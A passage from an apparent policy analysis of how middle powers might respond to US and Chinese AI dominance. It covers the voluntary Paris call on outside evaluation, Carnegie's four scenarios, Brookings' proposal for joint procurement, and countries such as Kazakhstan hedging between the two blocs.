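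The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties for the Paris call, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign it. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised in September to admit outside evaluators, so the call may have more effect on smaller developers. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but were not among the six governments that signed. Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to supervising models.

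| Text | Who adopted or signed it | Strongest commitment | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | the EU | developers must test models that pose a systemic risk | binding, with fines |
| Norway–Finland appeal, September | 20 countries and the Commission's president | none, only requests | none |
| Paris call, November | six governments and ten companies | companies allow some tests and shut down faulty systems | voluntary |
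| UK–Norway statement, November | two governments | to explore cooperation | none |

More such texts are likely. Norway will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to form a coalition of willing regulators. The six Paris governments could do something more useful now by writing the companies' promises into their own purchasing contracts. A ministry that buys AI services from OpenAI or Mistral could then demand its money back if the company refused an agreed test.

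### Four futures for middle powers

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argue that the right strategy depends on two things nobody can predict well: how fast frontier AI advances, and the "frontier premium", or the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open-weight models. Together these give four possible worlds. One of them, which the researchers call Chokepoint World, has fast progress and a large gap.

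| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, American companies keep their methods secret and prevent distillation, export controls hold China back, and the US government restricts the best systems as they gain military uses. Winter-Levy and his colleagues think the best option for some countries in this scenario is to control something frontier developers can't do without, so that the United States hesitates to cut those countries off.

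Other policies make more sense if the gap is small. A country that can download a model almost as good as the best gains little from bargaining for access, and should instead spend its money on helping hospitals, firms and ministries use AI well. Fast progress would make that urgent, and the government would also have to help people whose jobs change. If the gap is large but progress is slow, countries would have time to negotiate access to the better systems.

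The events of 2026 didn't clearly match one scenario. Open models were only months behind, which points to a small gap, but the June order was an early example of what a Chokepoint World would be like. A government can't wait to find out which world it will face, because a new industry takes years to build. Winter-Levy and his colleagues therefore recommend policies that work in several worlds. They consider supply-chain leverage valuable in almost all of them, and most valuable where middle powers face the greatest danger. That is good advice for the Netherlands or South Korea, but a country with no essential supplier would have to build one or join others that have one.

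### Brookings' case for buying together

Brookings recommends that middle powers pool only what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing, and let each country decide how to use the results. It calls this "modular sovereignty". These countries would concentrate on physical and industrial AI, meaning robots and the systems that run factories, power grids or railways, rather than try to match the leaders everywhere. American platforms are less established in those areas.

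China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, and Brookings doesn't expect middle powers to beat it on price. It recommends that they focus on hospitals, water systems, ports and telecommunications, where buyers may reject a Chinese controller however cheap it is. An electricity company in Spain, for example, might pay more for a Japanese system because a court in a friendly country could hold the supplier to account.

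To create that market, governments would commit a fixed share of their purchases in chosen fields for several years and open their tenders to one another's suppliers. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion worth of goods, services and works a year. One per cent of that, €20 billion, is twice the maximum that the EU and its members plan to spend on all the gigafactories. A supplier with a firm order can borrow against it, as Airbus did. Brookings contrasts this approach with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that produced years of work on standards but no product that anyone was responsible for.

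The policy would have a cost even though the money is already in public budgets. If the jointly developed systems cost a quarter more than the alternatives, €20 billion would buy what €16 billion buys today, and hospitals and railways would have to forgo €4 billion worth of purchases. World trade rules also limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, although they contain exceptions for security. Brookings estimates that the whole effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national instruments could supply only tens of billions.

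Brookings suggests starting with Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors and will develop models for robots and industry. Noetra plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which shows how much countries following this plan would still depend on US technology. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that middle powers will not achieve the autonomy they hope for, because AI is advancing rapidly and the gap between them and the leaders may grow. Brookings' plan is worth trying even if RAND is right about the frontier, because a country can benefit from a second AI supplier for its power grid without owning the world's best model. The plan should begin with one product and a few committed buyers, since the full funding isn't available.

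### Can a country stay in both camps?

Many governments would rather deal with both leaders than build a third group. Kazakhstan went furthest in 2026 by joining both Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organisation. It also signed the Norway–Finland appeal. According to Business Standard, it has a deal involving Nvidia to invest up to $10 billion in a "data centre valley", while local officials put Chinese direct investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, says that "everyone is hedging" but that her country is in a very precarious position.

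Others hedge without joining both groups. The Saudi company Humain has built a platform on an open Chinese model, and Saudi Arabia also has a deal for Nvidia's chips. Japan sides firmly with the United States on security, but a Japanese academic expects it to accept cheap Chinese models for low-risk uses. Indonesia has joined the Chinese organisation and wants to belong to both groups.

Washington may not allow this for long. According to Brookings, the State Department drafted a letter telling countries that they can't combine the Pax Silica declaration with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. Reuters reported the draft in August, but nobody outside the department knows whether it sent the letter. The draft doesn't name China, so Washington could also use the wording against a coalition of Europe, Japan and South Korea. Norway and Finland,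 which both belong to Pax Silica (ArcticToday, *Norway joins the Pax Silica initiative*), would have to take such a warning seriously.

How long a country can hedge between the two leaders depends partly on what it wants from each. Anyone can download an open Chinese model without signing anything, so Washington would find it hard to stop a Kazakh tax office from using one, but it can withhold the newest American chips much more easily. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that if the leaders come to see advanced AI as a decisive weapon, they will guard their systems closely, even from third countries. Kazakhstan could then keep its Chinese software but might have to leave the Chinese organisation to get American chips for its data centres.

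For now, both leaders have reason to be patient with uncommitted countries, since each would lose influence by driving them to the other. That also makes it harder for middle powers to act together. A government that can win investment from both Washington and Beijing by staying uncommitted gives up part of that advantage if it commits to joint tests or purchases. A coalition will attract such governments only if it offers them something neither leader does, such as a share of Europe's public contracts or a say in which tests a model must pass.
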